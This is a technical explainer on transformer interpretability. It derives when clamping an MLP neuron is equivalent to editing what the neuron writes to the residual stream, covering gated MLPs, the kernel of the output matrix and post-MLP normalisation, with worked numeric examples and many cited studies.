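# When clamping a neuron equals editing what it writes to the residual stream

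## How an MLP neuron acts on the rest of a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output, down to individual weights and internal values. Researchers in this field often run a language model, change an internal value partway through the computation, and record how the output changes. They commonly do this to a neuron, one of the thousands of units inside each MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer"). A researcher can clamp the neuron, which means holding its value at a chosen number, or instead add a vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of the model adds its result. Clamping changes one number and adding a vector changes hundreds or thousands, but the effect on the model is often identical because a neuron's value affects the rest of the model only through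 what its layer adds to the residual stream.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. After the last block, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token that could come next.

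Interpretability researchers usually describe how transformer layers interact in the terms set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This sum is called the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and layers influence one another only through it. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it.

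In symbols, with r for the stream at the start of a block, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, give the standard form:

r_mid = r + Attention(Norm(r))

r_out = r_mid + MLP(Norm(r_mid))

Attention at each position also reads the residual streams at earlier positions. The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights, so only attention moves information between positions.

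The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model that Jones (2026) studied in detail in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, each token's stream holds 896 numbers. Each of the 24 blocks has 4,864 neurons, for a total of about 117,000. Many neurons must therefore write in overlapping directions, and one cannot tell from a vector in the stream alone which neurons produced it.

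### Normalisation before each read

The function Norm in the equations rescales the vector that a layer is about to read. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LayerNorm(r) = g ⊙ (r − μ)/σ + β

The gain g and the shift β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the division did the useful work and that models could do without the subtraction. Their replacement, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the d entries:

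RMSNorm(r) = g ⊙ r / RMS(r), where RMS(r) = √((r_1² + … + r_d²)/d)

When the entries average to zero, this division is the same as LayerNorm's. Zhang and Sennrich measured comparable performance with running times 7% to 64% shorter, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use RMSNorm. (Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root so that they never divide by zero.)

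A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the division. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so with a gain of 1 the next layer reads (0.85, 1.13). Adding 5 to the first entry gives (8, 4), which has a root mean square of 6.32, so the next layer reads (1.26, 0.63). The normalised value of the second entry fell by almost half even though the entry itself did not change.

The normalisation before the MLP acts on a copy of the residual stream, so the stream itself keeps its full size. The standard block adds the MLP's output directly to the stream, although some architectures apply a second normalisation to the output first.

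### The MLP as a weighted sum of fixed vectors

Let x be the normalised vector that the MLP reads. The layer computes its hidden vector h and then its output:

h = φ(W_in x)

MLP(x) = W_out h + b = Σ h_i w_i + b

Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron. The nonlinearity φ turns the dot product of that row with x into the neuron's activation h_i. The simplest choice of φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GELU is similar but smooth. Some models add a bias before φ, which doesn't change anything below. The second line writes the product of W_out and h as a sum over neurons, where each term is column i of W_out scaled by h_i. Column i is the neuron's write vector w_i, and h_i w_i is the neuron's contribution.

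Take a stream with two dimensions and an MLP with three neurons, whose write vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −1). If the activations on some token are 2, 0 and 3, the contributions are (2, 0), (0, 0) and (3, −3), and the layer adds (5, −3) plus its bias to the stream. On another token the activations will differ, but the write vectors will be the same three vectors, since they are weights. (Papers that put the vector on the left of the matrix, as h W_out, store the write vectors as rows. The arithmetic is the same.)

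Most current models compute h in a slightly different way. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLPs with a gate, in which each neuron takes two linear readings of the input and multiplies them:

h = φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

This is the SwiGLU layer when φ is the Swish function, φ(z) = z·sigmoid(z). The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. At filling in missing text, SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

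The gate changes how h_i is computed but not the output formula. In a gated MLP, h_i is the product of the gate's value and a second reading of the input, and this product multiplies w_i, so the gate's value alone does not determine how much the neuron writes. The second reading can take either sign, so h_i can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron writes in the direction opposite to w_i. Zero therefore lies inside the range of h_i, whereas it is the minimum for a ReLU neuron.

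The model uses the hidden vector h only when W_out multiplies it. Later attention layers, later MLP layers and the final logits depend on h only through the residual stream, and so does attention from later tokens to this position. The activation h_i therefore affects later computation only through the neuron's contribution to the stream, h_i w_i. Because the weights fix w_i, the input can change only the size and sign of that contribution.

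A neuron's contribution to the residual stream can be very small for a typical token. Jones reports that the write vector of neuron 832 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B has length 0.606 and that the neuron's mean activation on a set of philosophical sentences was 0.27. At that activation, the neuron adds a vector of length 0.16 to a stream whose typical length at that layer is 189.

A neuron's contribution is a simple addition to the residual stream only until the next layer reads it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, objects to the common description of the stream as linear. Adding a vector v at one layer changes the final stream by v plus any changes in the later layers' outputs, which occur because every later read applies its own normalisation and every later MLP its own nonlinearity. The decomposition into contributions still holds, because Σ h_i w_i describes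 a single layer's output when it is written.

### From key-value memories to current practice

The view of an MLP as a sum of separate vectors goes back to 2020, when Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that an MLP has almost the same form as a neural memory. A neural memory is an earlier kind of network that compares its input with a list of keys and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding values. In an MLP, the rows of W_in are the keys, the write vectors are the values, and the activations are the weights.

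"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether neurons act like stored memories in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, human annotators read the 25 passages that activated it most, and they found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 13, for example, responded to text ending in a time range. The evidence about the write vectors was weaker. Multiplying a write vector by the model's output embedding gives a ranking of next tokens, and the paper checked whether the top token matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. It almost never did in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% of a random guess but still low. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases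 the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. The sum Σ h_i w_i is exact algebra, but the claim that its terms behave like stored memories is empirical and holds only in part.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) called the contributions h_i w_i "sub-updates" and separated what is constant in them from what varies. Ignoring normalisation, a sub-update changes the score of token t by h_i (e_t · w_i), where e_t is the token's output embedding. The factor e_t · w_i is the same for every input, and only h_i depends on context.

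The 2022 paper also describes an early use of clamping. The researchers picked ten neurons in GPT-2 whose write vectors favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and set all ten activations to 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to draw out abusive text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

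Work from 2026 still uses the same decomposition. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, wanted to stop models from reciting training text. Setting h_i to zero deletes everything a neuron contributes, including contributions to unrelated tasks, so they kept h_i as the model computes it and rewrote w_i in the weights. They tested this on 634 passages that the model OLMo-7B could reproduce. With at most five edits per passage, about 24% of the passages remained recoverable, compared with 32% under the closest earlier method. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) uses contributions for measurement in models that must answer from one of two documents. It sums h_i times the component of w_i along a "which document" direction over a selected set of neurons. That sum separated answers based on each document with an AUROC of 0.934,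 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, define a neuron as a single entry of h in models of protein sequences. They found that about 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer were enough for most of the performance of the mechanism that completes repeated segments.

### Editing the number and editing the vector

Clamping a neuron means setting h_i to a chosen value c, regardless of the input. Clamping can also mean keeping the residual stream's component along some direction within a set range, as in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026).

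Ablation removes a component's influence by overwriting its value. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives zero and the component's average as the usual replacements. Zero-ablating a neuron is the same as clamping it to c = 0.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run of the model (the base run) with activations saved from a run on a different input (the source run). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the base prompt "The Colosseum is in" and the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". If copying an activation from the source run into the base run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the city.

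Steering by addition changes the residual stream from r to r + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α sets the strength. An early paper on the method, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), built v by taking two opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracting the stream vectors of one from those of the other.

Clamping and ablating a neuron change the number h_i. Steering changes the vector r, and patching can change either. Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 made the same kind of edit, one by changing h_i and the other by changing r. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) changed h_i. To make a chat character more aloof, they raised the activation of neuron 7515 in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B, just before W_out multiplies it. They divided the increase by the length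 of the neuron's write vector, so that a dose of 0.3 always added a vector 30% as long as a typical stream vector. Three language models rated how distant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings rose from about 1.1 without the increase to between 2.6 and 3.0 with it, while adding equally long vectors through three random neurons in the same layer gave averages between 1.2 and 2.0.

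Jones steered Qwen2.5-0.5B along neuron 832 by adding a multiple of the neuron's write vector to the layer's output rather than changing the activation directly, reasoning that the two are equivalent. The strongest setting was equivalent to raising the activation by 37.4, more than a hundred times the neuron's mean activation on the philosophical sentences.

Both experiments shift an activation by a fixed amount but let it vary with the input, whereas a clamp holds it constant. Whether a result from one kind of experiment carries over to another depends on when editing h_i and editing the vector in the residual stream produce the same model behaviour. The formula Σ h_i w_i makes this question precise.

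## The exact equality and its conditions

Clamping neuron i changes one term in the sum of contributions. The neuron wrote h_i w_i before the clamp and writes c w_i after it, so the MLP's output changes by

c w_i − h_i w_i = (c − h_i) w_i

The other terms stay as they were, because every neuron in a layer computes its activation from the same input x and none of them reads another. The standard block adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, so the stream after the block changes by the same vector:

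r_out (neuron clamped) = r_out (neuron untouched) + (c − h_i) w_i

A researcher can therefore get the same stream vector by leaving the neuron alone and adding (c − h_i) w_i to the stream just after the MLP's write. The streams at all other positions also match at this depth, since neither edit has changed them. The next layer computes its output from these vectors alone, so its output is the same after either edit, and so is the output of every later layer, up to the logits. This holds even though normalisation, attention and later MLPs are nonlinear, because they receive the same inputs in both cases.

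The coefficient c − h_i depends on the input. If the clamp value c is 1, the matching residual addition is −2w_i on a token where the neuron's activation is 3, +0.8w_i where it is 0.2, and zero where it is 1. A clamp removes all variation in what the neuron writes. A residual edit can reproduce that only if its coefficient varies with the activation, so adding the same multiple of w_i at every token is a different intervention.

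Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the equality to define their ablations in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They replace a neuron's activation n_i with its average over a sample of text, n̄_i, and write the edited stream as x + (n̄_i − n_i) w_out, which is the formula above with c = n̄_i. Their neurons are in the last MLP layer, so this addition is the only change to the final stream, and only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the addition gives the stream right after the neuron's block. Clamping the neuron and editing the stream then change the later layers' outputs by the same amounts.

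### A two-dimensional example

Take a stream with two dimensions and an MLP with three neurons and no bias. The stream before the MLP's write is (1, 2). The write vectors are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), and the activations on this token are 3, 1 and 2. The MLP's output is

3·(2, 0) + 1·(1, 1) + 2·(0, −1) = (7, −1)

and the new stream is (1, 2) + (7, −1) = (8, 1).

Clamping neuron 1 to zero removes its contribution of (6, 0). The MLP's output becomes (1, −1) and the stream becomes (2, 1). Leaving the neuron at 3 and adding (0 − 3)·(2, 0) = (−6, 0) to the stream gives (8, 1) + (−6, 0) = (2, 1), the same vector.

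On another token, neuron 1 might have an activation of 0.5 and contribute (1, 0). Matching the clamp there would require adding (−1, 0). Adding (−6, 0) again would leave a net contribution of (−5, 0), the same as clamping the neuron to −2.5.

### What the equality requires

The formula requires that only a matrix multiplication and additions lie between the hidden vector h and the stream. It fails in models that normalise the MLP's output before adding it. In the example, the output (7, −1) has a root mean square of 5, so with a gain of 1 such a model would add (1.4, −0.2). After the clamp, the output (1, −1) has a root mean square of 1, so the model would add (1, −1). The clamp would therefore change the stream by (−0.4, −0.8), which is not a multiple of neuron 1's write vector.

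The addition must also be at the same layer and token position as the neuron. If a researcher adds the vector two blocks later, the blocks in between have already computed their outputs from the unedited stream. Adding it at a neighbouring token leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged at its own token and edits the stream at the wrong one.

Within the block, the right place is after the MLP's write and before the next layer's read. Adding (−6, 0) before the MLP in the example turns (1, 2) into (−5, 2). With RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the MLP then reads (−1.31, 0.53) instead of (0.63, 1.26), and all three activations can change. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive what happens in a gated MLP when its input changes by a small vector Δ. With g = W_gate x and p = W_up x for the two readings, the output changes by approximately

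W_out [ φ′(g) ⊙ p ⊙ (W_gate Δ) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_up Δ) ]

The first term comes from the gates and the second from the other reading. In general, both involve every neuron in the layer, so an addition before the MLP is a poor substitute for changing one neuron.

Adila and colleagues also distinguish editing the MLP's output from editing the stream after the block has added that output. Adding a fixed vector v has the same effect in either place, because r_mid + (MLP(x) + v) = (r_mid + MLP(x)) + v. The edits in their paper are instead trained functions of the vector they modify, and the same function generally produces a different change when applied to the MLP's output alone than when applied to the whole stream.

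Finally, the coefficient must use the activation from the current run. If a researcher recorded an activation of 3 on one prompt and the neuron's activation is 4 on the current prompt, adding −3w_i leaves w_i in the residual stream. The same error can occur on a single prompt if another intervention has changed an earlier layer since the recording.

These conditions are easy to check in software. *The Hook System*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes hooks, which are functions that a researcher attaches to named points in the model to record or replace the value passing through. The stream after block 5, for example, is named blocks.5.hook_resid_post. A researcher can run the model once with a hook that sets h_i to c, and once with one hook that records h_i and another that adds (c − h_i) w_i to the stream at the end of the block. If all the conditions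 hold, the two runs' logits agree up to rounding error.

### Several neurons at once

Edits to neurons in the same layer simply add up. To clamp a set S of neurons to values c_i, the matching addition is

Σ_{i in S} (c_i − h_i) w_i

with every h_i taken from the same run. Clamping neurons 1 and 3 of the example to zero takes (−6, 0) + (0, 2) = (−6, 2), which moves the stream from (8, 1) to (2, 3). This equals the incoming (1, 2) plus neuron 2's contribution of (1, 1).

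Clamps on neurons in different layers are harder to reproduce with residual additions, because an edit in one layer can change activations in later layers. Suppose neuron A is in layer 5 and neuron B is in layer 9, and B's activation is 2 in an unedited run. Clamping A to zero changes the stream that layer 9 reads, and B's activation moves to 5. Cancelling B's contribution now requires adding −5w_B. A researcher who used the old activation would add −2w_B and leave 3w_B in the stream. Clamping B to zero avoids this problem because a clamp overwrites the activation, whatever its value. To reproduce both clamps with residual additions, a researcher has to go through the layers in order and read each activation after all earlier edits have taken effect.

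Pruning, the permanent removal of neurons, shows the difference at scale. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, had an AI agent choose neurons to remove from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. Removing a neuron meant setting its two input rows and its write vector to zero, so each MLP computed

Σ (1 − m_i) h_i w_i

where m_i is 1 for a removed neuron and 0 for the rest. The agent's selections covered 12.5% to 15% of the model's 250,880 neurons, or more than 31,000. In any one layer, subtracting the removed neurons' summed contributions from the stream gives the same result as the removal. Subtracting contributions recorded in the intact model from all 28 layers does not, because most of the recorded activations would be out of date after the first few layers.

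The same issue arises in Hakimi and colleagues' method, which edits write vectors to stop a model from reciting training text. They choose the next edit by estimating how much each candidate would lower a target word's score if the neurons' activations stayed fixed. After each round of edits, they locate the relevant neurons again and recompute the scores on the edited model.

### Many tokens and generated text

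Clamping a neuron throughout a text takes a separate addition at each token t, with coefficient c − h_i(t). If the text is fixed and we edit only one layer, we can compute all of these coefficients from one unedited run, because the edit doesn't change that layer's activations at any token. It changes the stream only after the layer has computed them, and attention can carry the change to later tokens only in later layers.

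This no longer holds when the model generates the text itself. The edit may change which token the model picks, and that token becomes part of the later input. Koltcov and colleagues point out that one changed choice changes all the text after it, even when the model always picks its most probable token. The activations from an unedited run then belong to a different text, so the coefficient has to come from the run in progress.

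Generation software usually saves the attention layers' intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a clamp starts partway through a text, the results saved before that point come from the unedited stream. The matching residual addition must therefore start at the same token and use the same saved results. When the model picks tokens at random, the two runs also need the same random numbers.

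The equality is exact for real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, and the two edits perform the additions in a different order, so their logits can differ slightly. These small differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the generated texts diverge. Comparing the logits on a fixed text is therefore a more reliable check than comparing generated texts.

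Replacing a write vector w_i with w_i′ is the same as adding h_i (w_i′ − w_i) to the stream at every token the layer processes. Koltcov and colleagues describe such a weight change as a steering vector that the neuron's activation switches on.

A weight edit can also reproduce a change made at one token. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prove this for a class of edits that move the hidden vector h along a single direction and so add some vector a to the MLP's output. They replace W_out with W_out + a bᵀ, where b is any vector with b · h = 1. At the chosen token this adds (b · h) a = a. At another token with hidden vector h′ it adds (b · h′) a, which is usually not zero. They chose b to keep these extra additions small on typical text. The algebra guarantees a match only at the chosen token, but in experiments on GPT-2 XL they found negligible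 differences in the model's predictions when they used each kind of edit to make it give a false answer to a factual prompt.

### Clamping before the nonlinearity or at the gate

A researcher can also intervene on the neuron's pre-activation, z_i. In an MLP without a gate, h_i = φ(z_i), where z_i is the dot product of the neuron's input row with x. Setting z_i to z* fixes h_i at φ(z*), so this is an ordinary clamp with c = φ(z*). Setting h_i directly allows any value of c, but setting z_i allows only values that φ can produce, so c cannot be negative with ReLU or fall below about −0.17 with GELU.

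In a gated MLP, fixing the gate alone does not fix the activation. If a researcher holds a SwiGLU neuron's gate reading g_i at g*, the neuron contributes Swish(g*) p_i w_i, which still varies with the input through the second reading p_i. Swish(2), for instance, is about 1.76. With g* = 2, the neuron writes 5.28w_i on a token where p_i is 3 and −1.76w_i on a token where p_i is −1. The matching residual addition is

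(Swish(g*) − Swish(g_i)) p_i w_i

The exception is g* = 0. Swish(0) is zero, so the product is zero for any value of p_i, and this is a zero ablation. Holding both readings fixed also gives an ordinary clamp.

The equality concerns the product that W_out multiplies. Published descriptions do not always make clear which quantity an experiment changed, because papers use the same letters for different quantities. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up MLP layers, uses s for this product and h for the gate's value after Swish.

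The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also partly conventional. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, observe that reversing the signs of both the second reading's weights and the write vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because h_i becomes −h_i and w_i becomes −w_i. Clamping the rewritten neuron to +3 is then equivalent to clamping the original to −3. A similar rewriting can double the activation and halve the write vector. The clamp value c therefore has a definite meaning only together with w_i, but the vector (c − h_i) w_i is the same under either description. This is one reason to report the size of an intervention by the vector it adds to the stream, as Chawla and Dhiman did for their chat character.

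### Any direction in the hidden layer

Nothing in the derivation depends on changing a single neuron. If a researcher moves the hidden vector from h to h + αu, where u is any direction in the hidden layer, the MLP's output changes by

W_out (h + αu) − W_out h = α W_out u

Adding αu to the neuron activations h is equivalent to adding α W_out u to the residual stream. Clamping neuron i to c is the case where u has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so W_out u is w_i and α is c − h_i. For any unit vector u, setting α = c − u · h holds the component of h along u at c. In both cases, α depends on the input.

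In the two-dimensional example, raising neurons 2 and 3 by 1 each means u = (0, 1, 1). The stream changes by (1, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, 0), a direction in which neither neuron writes alone.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge from models, relies on this calculation. It starts from features that each assign weights to a small subset of an MLP's neurons. Combining those neurons' write vectors using these weights gives the direction the feature writes to the residual stream.

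### Why a residual edit has many hidden counterparts

Every change to the hidden vector corresponds to exactly one addition to the residual stream, but different hidden changes can produce the same addition because the hidden layer has more dimensions than the stream.

In the example, the hidden vector (3, 1, 2) produces the output (7, −1). The hidden vector (2, 3, 4) produces it as well:

2·(2, 0) + 3·(1, 1) + 4·(0, −1) = (7, −1)

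The difference between the two hidden vectors is (−1, 2, 2), and W_out maps this difference to zero. The set of all hidden directions that a matrix maps to zero is its kernel. Moving h along the kernel changes activations but not the stream, so it does not affect later layers. The directions orthogonal to the kernel form the row space of W_out. Any hidden change is the sum of a part in the kernel and a part in the row space, and only the row-space part affects the stream.

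The kernel is large in real models. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream with 768 dimensions. A matrix of this shape can preserve at most 768 independent directions, so the kernel has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. In the mathematics model that Koltcov and colleagues pruned, each MLP has 8,960 neurons and the stream has 1,536 dimensions, so the kernel has at least 7,424 dimensions, or 83% of the hidden space. The kernel is larger than these minimums if the write vectors don't span the stream.

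Makelov and colleagues tested whether the MLPs in GPT-2 small can write to every direction in the residual stream by computing the singular values of their output matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. A singular value of zero would mean that the MLP cannot write to some direction. Nearly all of the 100 smallest values in each of the 12 layers were well above zero, and they concluded that the matrices have full rank. Full rank means that the kernel has exactly 2,304 dimensions and that, for any residual vector, some change to the hidden activations produces it.

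The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written W_out⁺, finds one such change. For a matrix like this, with full rank and more columns than rows, it is

W_out⁺ = W_outᵀ (W_out W_outᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying W_out by W_out⁺ v gives v, so changing the hidden vector by W_out⁺ v adds exactly v to the stream. Adding any kernel vector of W_out to W_out⁺ v gives another solution, but W_out⁺ v is the shortest because it lies entirely in the row space.

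For the addition v = (−6, 0) in the example, the pseudoinverse gives the hidden change (−8/3, −2/3, −2/3). The activations move from (3, 1, 2) to (1/3, 1/3, 4/3), and the MLP's output is

(1/3)·(2, 0) + (1/3)·(1, 1) + (4/3)·(0, −1) = (1, −1)

This output is the same as the one from clamping neuron 1 to zero, although all three neurons have changed and none is at zero. The clamp's hidden change, (−3, 0, 0), equals the pseudoinverse's change plus (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), one third of the kernel vector found above.

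A residual vector therefore doesn't determine which neurons wrote it. Adding a vector along w_i can match clamping neuron i, but it also matches many coordinated changes to other neurons. An arbitrary steering vector may not match clamping any single neuron, because each neuron can only write along its own write vector. The pseudoinverse of W_out still gives a hidden change, usually spread over thousands of neurons, but the result may contain activations the model could never compute, such as negative ones with ReLU. If W_out stretches some direction only weakly, moving the residual stream in that direction also requires a very large hidden change.

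### Measurements of the hidden layer itself

The equality covers everything the model computes from the stream after the edit. A tool that reads the hidden vector h directly can still distinguish the two interventions. In the example, h is (0, 1, 2) after the clamp but still (3, 1, 2) after the residual addition.

One such tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal values. Makelov and colleagues trained linear probes on GPT-2 small's hidden MLP activations to predict how far the residual stream before the MLP pointed in a randomly chosen direction. On held-out text, the probes explained 71% of the variance on average. Because a probe takes the hidden activations as input, a clamp can change its prediction while the matching residual addition leaves it unchanged. Likewise, two hidden vectors that differ only along the kernel can produce different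 probe predictions but identical logits.

The clamp and the residual addition also give the same gradients if the software treats the coefficient c − h_i as a function of the input. Researchers use gradients to estimate how much an early value influences the output. The clamp makes the neuron's activation constant, so it blocks any influence that would pass through the neuron. With the residual addition, the neuron writes h_i w_i and the edit adds (c − h_i) w_i, so the dependence on h_i cancels. If a researcher instead stores the coefficient as a plain number, the logits are still the same but the gradients differ, because the edit no longer cancels the gradient through h_i w_i.

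## Architectures in which the equality changes form

The formula (c − h_i) w_i holds when the block adds the MLP's output to the residual stream unchanged. Many open models rescale, weight or redistribute that output first. Clamping a neuron in these models is still equivalent to an edit to the residual stream, but computing that edit requires more than the neuron's activation and write vector.

### Normalisation after the MLP

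Most transformers normalise only what a layer reads, a design known as pre-norm. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes models that normalise the layer's output as well:

r_out = r_mid + Norm_out(MLP(Norm_in(r_mid)))

Other papers call this sandwich norm. It is meant to keep the stream from growing too fast. If every layer adds a vector of roughly constant variance, the stream's variance grows about linearly with depth, whereas in pre-norm models it can grow exponentially.

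According to *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), Google's Gemma 1 is pre-norm only, and Gemma 2, 3 and 4 all have the extra normalisation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) confirms this for Gemma 4. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) puts OLMo 2 in the same group, and OLMo 3 also normalises its MLP outputs. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Kealty, Panahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model with a version of sandwich norm. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists sandwich norm for October 2026 releases from Liquid AI, Domyn and Aleph Alpha. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-4B are pre-norm, so the simple formula holds for the two steering experiments by Jones and by Chawla and Dhiman.

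In the two-dimensional example, clamping neuron 1 to zero changes the MLP's output from (7, −1) to (1, −1) and so lowers the divisor from 5 to 1. With unit gains, each neuron adds the following to the stream:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clamp (divided by 5) | (1.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0, −0.4) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| After the clamp (divided by 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |

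The clamp removes neuron 1's share and also makes the other two neurons write five times as much, although their activations do not change. A researcher who kept the divisor at 5 would predict a change of (−1.2, 0) instead of the actual (−0.4, −0.8).

In general, let m be the MLP's output before the clamp and m′ = m + (c − h_i) w_i the output after it. With gain g, the stream changes by

g ⊙ [ (c − h_i) w_i / RMS(m) + m′ (1/RMS(m′) − 1/RMS(m)) ]

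The part with (c − h_i) w_i is the change clamping would cause if the divisor stayed fixed. The part with m′ is the rescaling of everything the layer still writes. Trained gains also differ from 1, so even the fixed-divisor part points along g ⊙ w_i rather than w_i.

How much the rescaling matters depends on the neuron. If a neuron's contribution is a tenth as long as the output and at right angles to the rest of it, zeroing the neuron shortens the output by about 0.5%, and the change from rescaling is only about 5% as large as the removed contribution. If the contribution instead points the same way as the whole output, the rescaling cancels the removal completely. For example, zeroing a neuron that contributed (3.5, −0.5) to the output (7, −1) leaves (3.5, −0.5), which normalises to the same vector as (7, −1), so the stream does not change.

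The normalisation also limits how much a large clamp can change the layer's output. With unit gains, the layer always writes a vector of length √d, or about 1.41 in two dimensions. Clamping neuron 1 to 100 gives (201, −1) before normalisation and about (1.41, −0.01) after it, compared with (1.4, −0.2) without the clamp. A high clamp value therefore mostly suppresses the other neurons' contributions, whereas adding 97·(2, 0) directly to the stream would change its first coordinate by 194.

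For the same reason, many residual additions have no counterpart in the hidden layer. In the normalised example, adding (−6, 0) to the stream would require the layer to write (−4.6, −0.2). No set of activations can produce that vector, because its length is more than three times the fixed length of the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, any residual addition can be matched by some change to the hidden activations.

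The residual edit that matches a clamp is the difference between the two normalised outputs:

g ⊙ m′/RMS(m′) − g ⊙ m/RMS(m)

A researcher needs the full vector m, as well as h_i, to compute the equivalent edit to the residual stream. It is often simpler to add (c − h_i) w_i to the MLP's output before the second normalisation, where the original equality is still exact, and then let the model apply the normalisation as usual.

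### Attribution in a fixed run

Attribution divides what the model computed on one input among its components. It needs no intervention, so the researcher can record the divisor RMS(m) and treat it as a fixed number. Multiplying each neuron's contribution by g/RMS(m), entry by entry, gives its exact share of what the layer added to the stream, as in the first row of the table. This is called folding the normalisation into the contributions.

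Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, had to use this fold to find which attention heads in OLMo 3 write the direction that leads the model to refuse harmful requests. The heads' contributions added up to 3.05 times the actual value without the fold and 0.9999 times with it. The same calculation on Llama 3.1, which has no normalisation there, gave a ratio of 1.0008 without any correction.

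The folded shares do not predict the effect of an ablation. In the example, neuron 1's share is (1.2, 0), but zeroing the neuron changes the stream by (−0.4, −0.8). Experiments that run the edited model avoid this problem because the model recomputes the divisor. Correcting the attributions did not change Reblitz-Richardson's main patching result.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, derives an exact formula for Gemma 2 that includes the moving divisor. The study compares pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and measures how much more the MLP writes along a "truth" direction v for the true sentence than for the false one. Let a stand for the neurons' gate values, p for their second readings and s for 1/RMS(m). The vector q = W_outᵀ(g ⊙ v) gives how strongly each neuron's activation counts along v, and P = q · (a ⊙ p) is the total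 before division. A bar marks the average over the two sentences and Δ the difference between them. Then the difference in what the MLP writes along v is

s̄ q · (Δa ⊙ p̄) + s̄ q · (ā ⊙ Δp) + Δs P̄

The terms are the parts of the difference due to the gates, the second readings and the normalisation. The formula is exact for changes of any size, because the difference between two products xy always equals x̄ Δy + ȳ Δx. Vicidomini compared it with the values that Gemma 2 wrote and found a relative error of 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. In a pre-norm model s is constant, so the last term is zero.

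The same arithmetic works for a run before and after a clamp. In the example, along the direction (1, 0), s rises from 0.2 to 1 and P falls from 7 to 1. The neuron's part is 0.6 × (−6) = −3.6 and the normalisation's part is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, for a total of −0.4. The earlier formula, which kept the original divisor, gave −1.2 and 0.8. Both splits add up exactly to the same total, so the share of an effect attributed to the normalisation depends partly on the convention a researcher picks.

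### Zeroing a whole layer

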